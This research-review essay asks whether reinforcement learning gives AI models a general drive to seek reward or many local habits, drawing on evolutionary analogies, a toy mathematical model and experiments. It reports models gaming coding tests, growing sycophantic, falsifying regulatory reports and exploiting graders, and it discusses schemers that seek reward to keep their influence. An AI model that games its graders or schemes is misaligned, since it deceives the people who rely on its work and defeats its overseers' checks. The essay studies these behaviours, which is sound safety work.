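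The book's main example is food, according to SuperSummary's study guide. Selection for eating energy-rich food left people with a liking for sugar, fat and salt. Yet people often prefer ice cream to bear fat with honey and salt, even though the bear fat mixture contains more energy, and some deliberately choose sucralose, a sweetener with no calories. An observer who knew only that selection favoured energy would not have predicted either choice.

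Yudkowsky and Soares list several ways such gaps can arise in AI. Developers may not be training the behaviour they think they are, the model may form motives that differ from the behaviour that earned reward, and it may act on those motives differently once it has more power. They conclude that a mature AI's preferences will be "complicated, practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

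That argument is about whether AI will share human values, but it is also relevant to reward-seeking. If training doesn't produce the motive developers intend, it may not produce a desire for reward either. The book therefore relies on the same observation as Turner, and someone who accepts that observation has less reason to expect an AI that wants only reward.

Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* argues that the differences between gradient descent and natural selection make human-like values even less likely in AIs. Our ancestors benefited from seeming like good friends, and genes that made them real friends were a simple way to achieve that. The genome had no room for a complete guide to lying, and people needed to seem honest before they were clever enough to work out when a lie was safe. A model trained by gradient descent can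 hold a huge number of separate patterns, so it could learn to be honest only where honesty is rewarded.

Another part of the supplement, *Human Values Are Contingent*, offers a similar guess about empathy. Our ancestors could predict other people by using their own brains as a model, which may be why we wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. An AI doesn't begin with a human-like brain to use this way.

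These guesses are plausible, but they weaken the book's use of evolution as a precedent. If a small genome explains why humans became sincere friends instead of calculating ones, it may also help explain why humans have separate drives instead of a desire for fitness. We could then learn less from the human case about a process without that limit.

The limit on the genome is central to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a reply by the founders of the AI company Mechanize. They compare evolution to training an algorithm that then trains a network, so it would be unsurprising if the network's habits were hard to predict from the goal of the outer process. Gradient descent works on the network itself, so they expect its results to follow the training much more closely. Their example is a child who grows up in a culture where everyone considers lending money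 at interest immoral. The child will very probably agree, so in this case, they write, "You do get what you train for."

The example supports them on values that a learner meets constantly and in plain form. But it offers little reassurance about reward-seeking, because it doesn't show what a developer has trained for. If the tests in training are faulty, a model that learned exactly what its training rewarded would pass the tests without satisfying the user.

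Barnett and colleagues also object that the book has almost no evidence from real models. In its supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares list incidents that they think fit their theory, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of these behaviours are recognisably human, not alien. They are right that cheating is human, but a human-like motive can still be directed at the grader, as it is in students who work out what the examiner wants and write only that.

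Other critics reject the analogy altogether. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls the book's claim that AI will end up badly misaligned, however developers train it, "barely justified". *The Evolution Argument Sucks* restates the analogy as the argument that evolution is like the error that training reduces, humans don't want to reduce it, and so AIs won't want to reduce theirs. It objects that evolution has no goals for humans to have missed. That is true, but neither does gradient descent. The comparison needs only a standard that consistently decided which changes lasted, whether or not anyone intended it.

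Some critics suggest dog breeding as a closer parallel, because breeders, like AI developers, choose both the animals' surroundings and the behaviour to reward. Most dogs are friendly to people as a result, which is encouraging. However, it is hard to tell whether a friendly dog wants to please its owner or wants the food and attention that follow, and the same is true of a language model.

### Comparing the processes feature by feature

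Neither mapping fits in every respect, so it is more useful to ask which features of human evolution produced each result and whether AI training shares them. The table covers two lessons. The assembly lesson is that selection can build a complex capacity from parts it kept for other reasons, as long as the earlier stages were useful. The separate-drives lesson is that selection for one quantity can leave a creature with many proxies for it that never merge. The last two columns give a judgement on whether each difference weakens the lesson for a language model in reinforcement learning.

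| Feature | Human evolution | AI training | Weakens the assembly lesson? | Weakens the separate-drives lesson? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of changes | Blind mutation | Gradients computed for every weight | Slightly | Slightly |
| What changes | A small genome that has to build a brain | The weights themselves | No | Partly |
| Feedback | Once per life | On every attempt | No | Yes |
| Idea of the target | No ancestor could conceive of fitness | The model has read about reward | No | Yes, more than any other difference |
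| Stability | What raised fitness kept changing | One rule within a run, but new rewards between stages | No | No |
| After training | A new environment, with little selection since | A new environment, but developers can train again | No | Partly |

Mutations arise whether or not they help, whereas a gradient points in the direction that helps most. In a network with N weights, a small step in a random direction typically achieves about 1/√N as much as a step of the same length along the gradient (about 1/32,000 for a billion weights), and half of the random steps make things worse. Gradient descent can therefore coordinate changes across a whole network, while Samuelson and Swinkels thought selection could hardly ever coordinate enough mutations to build an understanding of what food is for. This slightly weakens the lesson that drives stay separate, because a new general motive might need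 many coordinated changes.

The advantage is smaller in reinforcement learning, where the gradient comes from actions that the model happened to take. The calculation about rare thoughts still applies, so a model that never thinks about its grader gets no direct push towards doing so. Following the gradient also makes it harder to pass through a harmful stage, as five of the 23 Avida populations did just before EQU evolved. That slightly weakens the lesson about building functions from older parts, but most of the useful steps in Avida didn't depend on harmful ones.

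The size of the genome matters more. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* puts it at 3 billion DNA letters, or about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. An adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections between neurons, so the genome has about one bit for every 17,000 of them. That is too little to specify what a person should want in each situation. The genome can build circuits that respond to simple signals such as sweetness, and leave the rest to learning. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, has 405 billion weights. At the usual 16 bits each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, over a thousand times as much as the genome, and training can adjust all of them.

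Gradient descent changes the weights directly, so it can strengthen any motive that affects behaviour, including one that would be hard to encode in genes. This removes one reason for separate drives. But a network also has more room than a genome, and if it can store a separate habit for every kind of task, it has less need for a single motive that covers them all. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that language models, at least those of 2024, consisted largely of a huge collection of fairly shallow patterns, although they call this a wild guess. The difference between weights and genes therefore only partly weakens the lesson about separate drives. It doesn't weaken the lesson that new functions are built from older parts, because a network can reuse old parts whether or not a genome had to encode them.

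Selection gets its information about a person's life from the number of descendants they leave. Pope calculates that if a brain changes itself only twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion changes over a 20-year generation, while the genome gets a single round of selection. In reinforcement learning, every attempt produces a score and can change the network. In Robson and Robalino's example of two ways of life, a hundred trials of each would cut the chance of a wrong choice from one in three to less than one in a million. Poor feedback is therefore a much weaker reason to expect separate drives in an AI.

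Two details qualify this conclusion. The score usually arrives at the end of an attempt that may contain thousands of words of reasoning, so a single pass strengthens useless thoughts along with useful ones. Training needs many attempts to separate them. The model also usually doesn't perceive the score the way people taste sugar, because the training program uses it to change the weights and need not show it to the model. A model that pursues reward therefore has to pursue something it has inferred. Frequent feedback helps the assembly lesson, because it lets training detect smaller benefits at each stage.

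The most important difference is whether the learner can think about the target. Pope argues that selection never gave people a desire for fitness because their ancestors had no concept of it. He compares the task to landing a plane at a particular airport by shaping its body before take-off, without knowing where the airport is. Yudkowsky had made the same factual point in an early essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, but he takes the human case as a warning about AI. Pope thinks we can't infer anything from an ancestor's ignorance about a model that will understand human values during training.

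Pope's point also applies to reward, which a pretrained language model has read about before reinforcement learning begins. Humans, by contrast, acquired the concept of fitness after nearly all the selection that produced their drives. Modern people can understand fitness and don't adopt it as a goal, but this is weak evidence about a model that understands reward while training is still changing its motives.

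Still, having a concept doesn't guarantee that it will control behavior, as the wish for grandchildren shows. A model that knows what rewards are in general may also guess wrong about how a particular task is graded. This difference therefore weakens the separate-drives lesson but doesn't reverse it. The assembly lesson still holds, although later training has less to assemble because pretraining has already supplied some of the parts.

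Differences in stability matter little to the comparison. Fitness remained the standard throughout human evolution, while the traits that raised it kept changing, as Sotala illustrates with peppered moths. Within one reinforcement learning run, the rule that turns scores into updates is fixed, but each task can have its own grader. Between stages, developers change what they reward, from predicting text to pleasing human raters to passing tests. So both processes combine a constant abstract standard with changing demands. Changing demands also aren't necessary for assembling functions from older parts, since EQU evolved in many Avida populations even though the rewards in each stayed the same.

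The last difference is in what happens when conditions change after training. Pope objects to treating the ancestral world as training and the modern world as deployment, because each modern person's brain learned from scratch in the modern world. Comparing our ancestors with us therefore means comparing two separately trained systems, which he expects to differ more than one trained model would between two settings. The objection works well for ice cream, because each person learns to like it by eating it. It works less well for contraception, which would have separated the desire for sex from fitness even if nobody had learned anything new.

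A language model that meets new situations with fixed weights is in a similar position. Its habits may persist where they no longer serve the purpose that made them useful. However, developers can observe this and retrain the model in the new situations, which might take days or weeks, whereas natural selection has had only a few generations to act since contraception became common. This difference partly weakens the separate-drives lesson. If the retraining rewards the model on cases where its habits used to earn low scores, it could repair those habits one by one. It could also strengthen a motive to work out what the grader wants, because that motive would have scored well in the new cases from the start.

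## When training would favour one reward-seeking pattern over many local habits

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 post, presents a small mathematical model of when training would favour a single motive to seek reward over separate habits for each kind of task. In the model, this depends on how often the AI already reasons about reward, how much that reasoning helps, and how far an improvement on one kind of task carries over to others.

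### Two ways of earning reward

The toy model sorts an AI's attempts at a task into two kinds. In some attempts, the AI reasons about reward and acts on that reasoning. In the rest, it relies on local skill, meaning heuristics that work on this kind of task and may not help elsewhere. Let p be the share of attempts of the first kind, S the average reward on those attempts, and L the average reward on the rest:

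expected reward = p × S + (1 − p) × L

The toy model sets p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z can be any number. This is the logistic curve from the comparison with Turner's blue wall, so the same rule applies:

growth of z ∝ p(1 − p)(S − L)

The new element is that S and L also improve with practice. If each of them is a logistic curve of its own underlying number, then:

growth of S's number ∝ p × S(1 − S)
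growth of L's number ∝ (1 − p) × L(1 − L)

Each skill improves in proportion to the share of attempts that use it, and more slowly as its reward nears the maximum of 1.

Suppose that p is 0.001, S is 0.6, L is 0.3, and all three numbers have the same learning rate. Then z grows at 0.001 × 0.999 × 0.3, or about 0.0003 per unit of time, while L's number grows at 0.999 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 0.21. Local skill improves 700 times as fast as the AI takes up the better method. L catches up with S after about five units of time, and by then p has grown by less than a thousandth of its starting value.

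From that point on, reasoning about reward lowers the average score, so training makes it rarer. But the decline is very slow, because z still changes in proportion to p. p would take more than 2,500 units to fall by half. An AI could therefore keep a rare habit of reasoning about reward through a whole training run that slightly discouraged it, and still have it if new tasks made it useful.

According to the post, reward-seeking can win in a single environment (one kind of task with its own way of scoring) in two ways. Either S starts well ahead and local skill improves slowly, or S starts level with L but improves so quickly that it pulls away.

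### Adding environments

Suppose the AI trains on N equally difficult environments. Suppose also that any increase in how often or how well it reasons about reward in one environment carries over fully to all the others, but local skill doesn't transfer at all. Then z and S's number both grow N times as fast as before, while L's number grows at the old rate.

With 700 environments, z and L's number start out growing equally fast. Fewer are enough for reward-seeking to win, because S also improves faster and stays ahead for longer. Solving the three equations numerically from the same starting point gives these outcomes:

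| Environments | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1 | L overtakes S after about 5 units, with p still 0.001 |
| 300 | L overtakes S after about 9 units, with p at about 0.0016 |
| 500 | p passes one half after about 10 units |
| 700 | p passes one half after about 5 units |

Training starts to favour reward-seeking over local habits at roughly 400 environments. If the habit of seeking reward transfers between environments but the skill of using it doesn't, the threshold is about 1,200. If local skill transfers as well as reward-seeking does, adding environments doesn't change which one training favours, because both are learned faster by the same amount.

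While p is small, the result depends on N multiplied by p, so a habit that starts out ten times rarer needs ten times as many environments. The post reports a similar relationship, a roughly straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and proposes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. The slope stayed similar when the author simulated varied environments with less transfer between dissimilar ones.

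Training in more environments doesn't always favour reward-seeking. If only the habit of reasoning about reward transfers, adding environments multiplies whatever advantage or disadvantage it has, so the habit disappears faster where S stays below L. If the skill also transfers well, each added environment makes S improve faster, which can create an advantage that wasn't there at the start. The post predicts that in most such cases, enough environments would make reward-seeking win.

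### The toy model's assumptions

The post's author warns against taking the details seriously and calls several of the assumptions unrealistic. The main ones are:

- Every attempt either involves reward-seeking or doesn't, with nothing in between.
- A single number describes the tendency to seek reward in each environment.
- Getting better at the task without thinking about reward doesn't help when the AI does think about it, and the reverse is also true.
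- The effects of different environments simply add up.
- The AI trains on all environments at once. (The author tried an order of increasing difficulty and thought the conclusions were similar.)
- Training continues until nothing changes any more.

The example depends most on the assumption about separate skills. An AI that learns to write better programs can use that skill whether it is trying to help the user or to please the grader. If all of the skill carries over, L never overtakes S, and the gap between them reflects only the tasks on which the grader and the user want different things. In the earlier example with faulty tests in 5% of tasks, following the score gained 0.031 per task. If the gap stayed at that size, p would take about 33,000 units to grow from 0.001 to one half in a single environment, and about 47 units with 700 environments and full transfer. The author also expects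 that reward-seeking would win more easily if it could benefit from local skill.

One commenter pointed out that the model leaves out the resources needed to maintain each skill. If reward-seeking works only by drawing on local skill, an AI would do better to improve the local skill than to maintain both. But one general skill might take fewer resources than hundreds of separate ones.

The author thinks testing the assumptions on existing large training runs would be hopeless, because nobody could isolate any one of them. The author instead suggests building small test cases where researchers can set the size of the skill gap and the starting frequency of reward reasoning, then measure whether that reasoning transfers further than local heuristics do.

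Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) offers some support for the first equation. It borrows an equation from population genetics in which the log-odds of a behaviour (the z of the toy model) grow in proportion to p(1 − p) times the behaviour's advantage in reward. The researchers measured both quantities before reinforcement learning began and fitted one constant on a single run. The equation then predicted whether training under different reward functions would make a particular misbehaviour more or less common. A companion equation for the growth of reward predicted the gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simpler prediction based on the model's best result in several tries.

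This is the company's own account, and the behaviours it describes, such as overusing formatting, were probably common from the start. The researchers measured them in a few dozen groups of scored answers, probably too few to catch a habit that occurs once in a thousand attempts. The equations also do not cover transfer. Still, the result suggests that simple formulas like these can describe real training fairly well.

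### Why one general motive might win, and why it might not

The toy model's case for reward-seeking rests on generality, and others have made the same argument without the mathematics. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* starts from the observation that quite different motives can earn the highest reward. An AI might want reward itself, it might be a schemer that pursues reward only to keep its influence for some later purpose, or it might have a "kludge" of narrower motives that together produce the same behaviour. Since all three score equally well, something other than reward must determine which one training produces.

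Simplicity is one possible reason training would favour a single reward-seeking motive over many local habits. A motive that applies in every context gets reinforced in more situations than one that applies in a few, and training methods that penalise complexity might favour the single motive too. A schemer also has a single goal, but it has to reason that seeking reward serves that goal, and it might lose this extra step if training never requires it.

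This argument favours broad motives in general, not only reward-seeking. *Fitness-Seekers* describes an AI that wants developers to deploy it, and another that cares only about the credit training gives its current action. When a single reward arrives at the end of an attempt, the second AI behaves exactly like an ordinary reward-seeker. According to the post, it is far from certain that any of these motives will arise.

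Training may leave an AI with a mixture of motives because it can't select between motives that lead to the same behaviour. It tends to keep whichever one it finds. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates this with a task that has two equally rewarded ways to succeed and one way to fail. Suppose the successful ways begin at 20% and 5% of attempts and earn 1, while the failing way earns 0. The average reward is 0.25, so the logit for the first way (the number that sets how often the AI uses it) grows at 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, and the logit for the second grows at 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.0375. The more common way gains four times as fast and pulls further ahead, although it earns no more reward. On tasks with reliable tests, trying to help and trying to score well could be two such ways, and whichever the AI does more often at the start would have the advantage.

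A motive that gets more reward can still become dominant later in training. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest work succeeds on 80% of tasks and cheating always succeeds. If cheating starts out rare enough, training first makes honest work dominant, but with enough further training, cheating takes over. A mixture of honest habits might therefore be only temporary. When training samples a limited number of attempts, some runs learn to cheat early because of a few lucky ones.

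Geodesic also suggests that an AI may be in a "motivational superposition", in which several motives contribute to an action and no single motive is the reason for it. This would describe a language model that at once wants to help, has a habit of running the tests, and expects a good score. The group presents its models as aids to intuition, and they cover only one task, so they don't show whether the same motive would dominate on every task.

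A commenter on *Physics of RL* argued that thinking about reward might lead an AI to good strategies across many tasks, but that a drive suited to a particular kind of task may bring the best strategy to mind more directly. A chess player who likes open positions probably finds strong moves faster than one who thinks only about winning. Symons made a similar point about the instruction "win".

### Human drives in the same terms

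The toy model can also describe human evolution if p is the share of people who choose what to do for the sake of fitness, S is their reproductive success, and L is the reproductive success of people with ordinary drives. But in the simplest model of natural selection, z grows in proportion to S − L, without the factor p(1 − p).

The difference matters for rare traits. If one person in a thousand carries a gene for some desire, selection acts on that desire through every choice the person makes in their life. An AI that reasons about reward in one attempt out of a thousand gets feedback on that reasoning only in that attempt. With p at 0.001, the same advantage therefore makes z grow about a thousand times faster under natural selection than in the toy model.

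So rarity doesn't explain why p stayed near zero in humans. A heritable desire for fitness that gave its carriers a 1% advantage would have spread from one person in a thousand to half the population in about 700 generations, unless chance eliminated it first. Modern humans have existed for about 10,000 generations. Either the desire never arose, because nobody had the concept, or it brought no advantage over the drives people already had.

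Human life offered plenty of different "environments" in the toy model's sense, and planning would have allowed transfer between them. Someone who wanted descendants could have applied that wish to food, friendship, courtship and travel, so one inherited change would have affected all of them. But the drives humans did evolve weren't purely local either. A taste for sweetness works on fruits that nobody in the family has eaten before, and a desire for status works in a fishing village or at a royal court.

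Hunger and the drive to mate also evolved hundreds of millions of years before any animal could plan for grandchildren, so L was already high by then. Since distant consequences are hard to predict, S was probably no higher. If so, applying the wish for descendants to more areas of life would have added almost no advantage. Transfer could still have raised S if people had become better at planning for descendants, but one lifetime gives too little feedback for them to improve much.

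A language model differs mainly in its starting point. It has read about graders before reinforcement learning begins, and it meets new kinds of tasks on which its local habits still work poorly. On those tasks, L is low and reasoning about what the tests check may help immediately.

### What experiments show about transfer

The strongest reason to expect one general motive is that cheating learned on one kind of task appears on others. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes training a model to exploit its reward either by gaming coding tasks, by padding answers, or by sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and then testing it for all three behaviours. Training on code gaming alone raised sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy alone raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. Training on all three had a larger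 effect than training on any one.

These increases could come from one motive or from several habits that grow together. The same study offers a hint about which, because it also trained detectors to recognise cheating and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector trained on sycophancy or padding scored 0.75 to 0.77 on the other, but detectors transferred to or from code gaming scored only 0.55 to 0.62. Code gaming therefore seems to look quite different inside the model from the other two, which fits a mixture of habits better than a single motive, although the detectors may miss something all three have in common.

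According to Højmark and colleagues, earlier work by MacDiarmid and others (2025) found that training models on open reward hacking made them misbehave more on prompts unlike those in training. Højmark and colleagues interpret this as models coming to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task well. They also note that "inoculation prompting", in which the training prompt permits or requests the exploit, partly prevents the spread. If the cheating habit simply carried over to other tasks, permission should make little difference. The spread seems to depend on what the model learns about its own behaviour, not just on how often it cheats.

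Højmark and colleagues' results support some transfer of the motive. Their finding about o3 and broken promises also held on a second honesty test, where the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports. Beliefs about the grader again had a small effect on the early snapshot and a large effect on the late one. The main evidence against a single motive is that the trend varied between sets of tasks, which the toy model allows if transfer is incomplete.

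Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents easily exploited environments differently from others, and that this difference grew during training. Such a model could seek reward where the checks are weak and rely on ordinary habits elsewhere. Averaged over all its tasks, its reward-seeking would look like a weak general motive.

The skill of exploiting rules may also transfer, which in the toy model lowers the number of environments needed from about 1,200 to about 400. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes models trained to find exploitable gaps in regulations. The best model trained only on historical regulations found over 15 percentage points more of the gaps in invented regulations than models trained on the invented ones did. Choosing the best of several snapshots inflates this result somewhat. The training also rewarded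 models for finding gaps as their assigned task, so the experiment measures a transferable ability (S in the toy model), not how often a model would choose to use it.

Local habits also transfer to new settings, which weakens the assumption that most favours reward-seeking. Reflection AI trained its model on tasks in which a simulated user left out information, so asking questions helped. The model then began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations, and the company had to add penalties to stop it. A habit of asking questions is enough to explain this, without any motive directed at the grader.

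In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), a model chose between a key that usually worked and a hammer that was better after enough failures. Where the model rarely tried the hammer, training cut the small probability of switching by a quarter to a half. Yet in one run, the probability of switching rose by 93 percentage points under a rule for which the model had never tried the hammer in training, presumably because it had learned to switch under the other rules. Transfer can therefore strengthen a behaviour where the model never tried it, which gets past the sampling limit that the must-exist-first objection relies on. This can happen for a useful habit as easily as for reward-seeking.

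A whole way of behaving may also transfer. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model to answer as one of two characters, chosen at random. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the opposite. The two sets of questions were identical except for the label. Reinforcement learning on A questions made the model answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, and its accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero, although it could have answered the B questions just as well.

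Barzdukas and colleagues also proved that when training adjusts only the mixture of fixed ways of behaving, those with the highest average reward displace all others. This favours a single way of behaving, but that one may not work well on tasks outside the training set. The researchers built the two characters into the model and gave each a name, so full transfer was part of the design. Ordinary training may not produce such separate characters.

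Evidence for a lasting mixture comes from much simpler agents that never had a concept of reward. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, most of them first on one object and then on another. They then placed pairs of objects in a maze and recorded which one each agent went to. A simple ranking of the objects predicted about 90% of the choices on pairs it had not been fitted to, so the agents' choices were fairly consistent.

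After training on the second object, agents still valued features of the first, such as its shape, even when the second object lacked them. When the two objects shared a feature, agents valued that feature more strongly and learned much less about the second object's new features. The order of training therefore affected what an agent ended up wanting.

A language model that learns to please users before it learns to pass tests might keep the first motive in the same way. But all its tasks have reward in common. If the model represents reward at all, the strengthening of shared features would favour reward-seeking, and later tasks would add fewer motives of their own.
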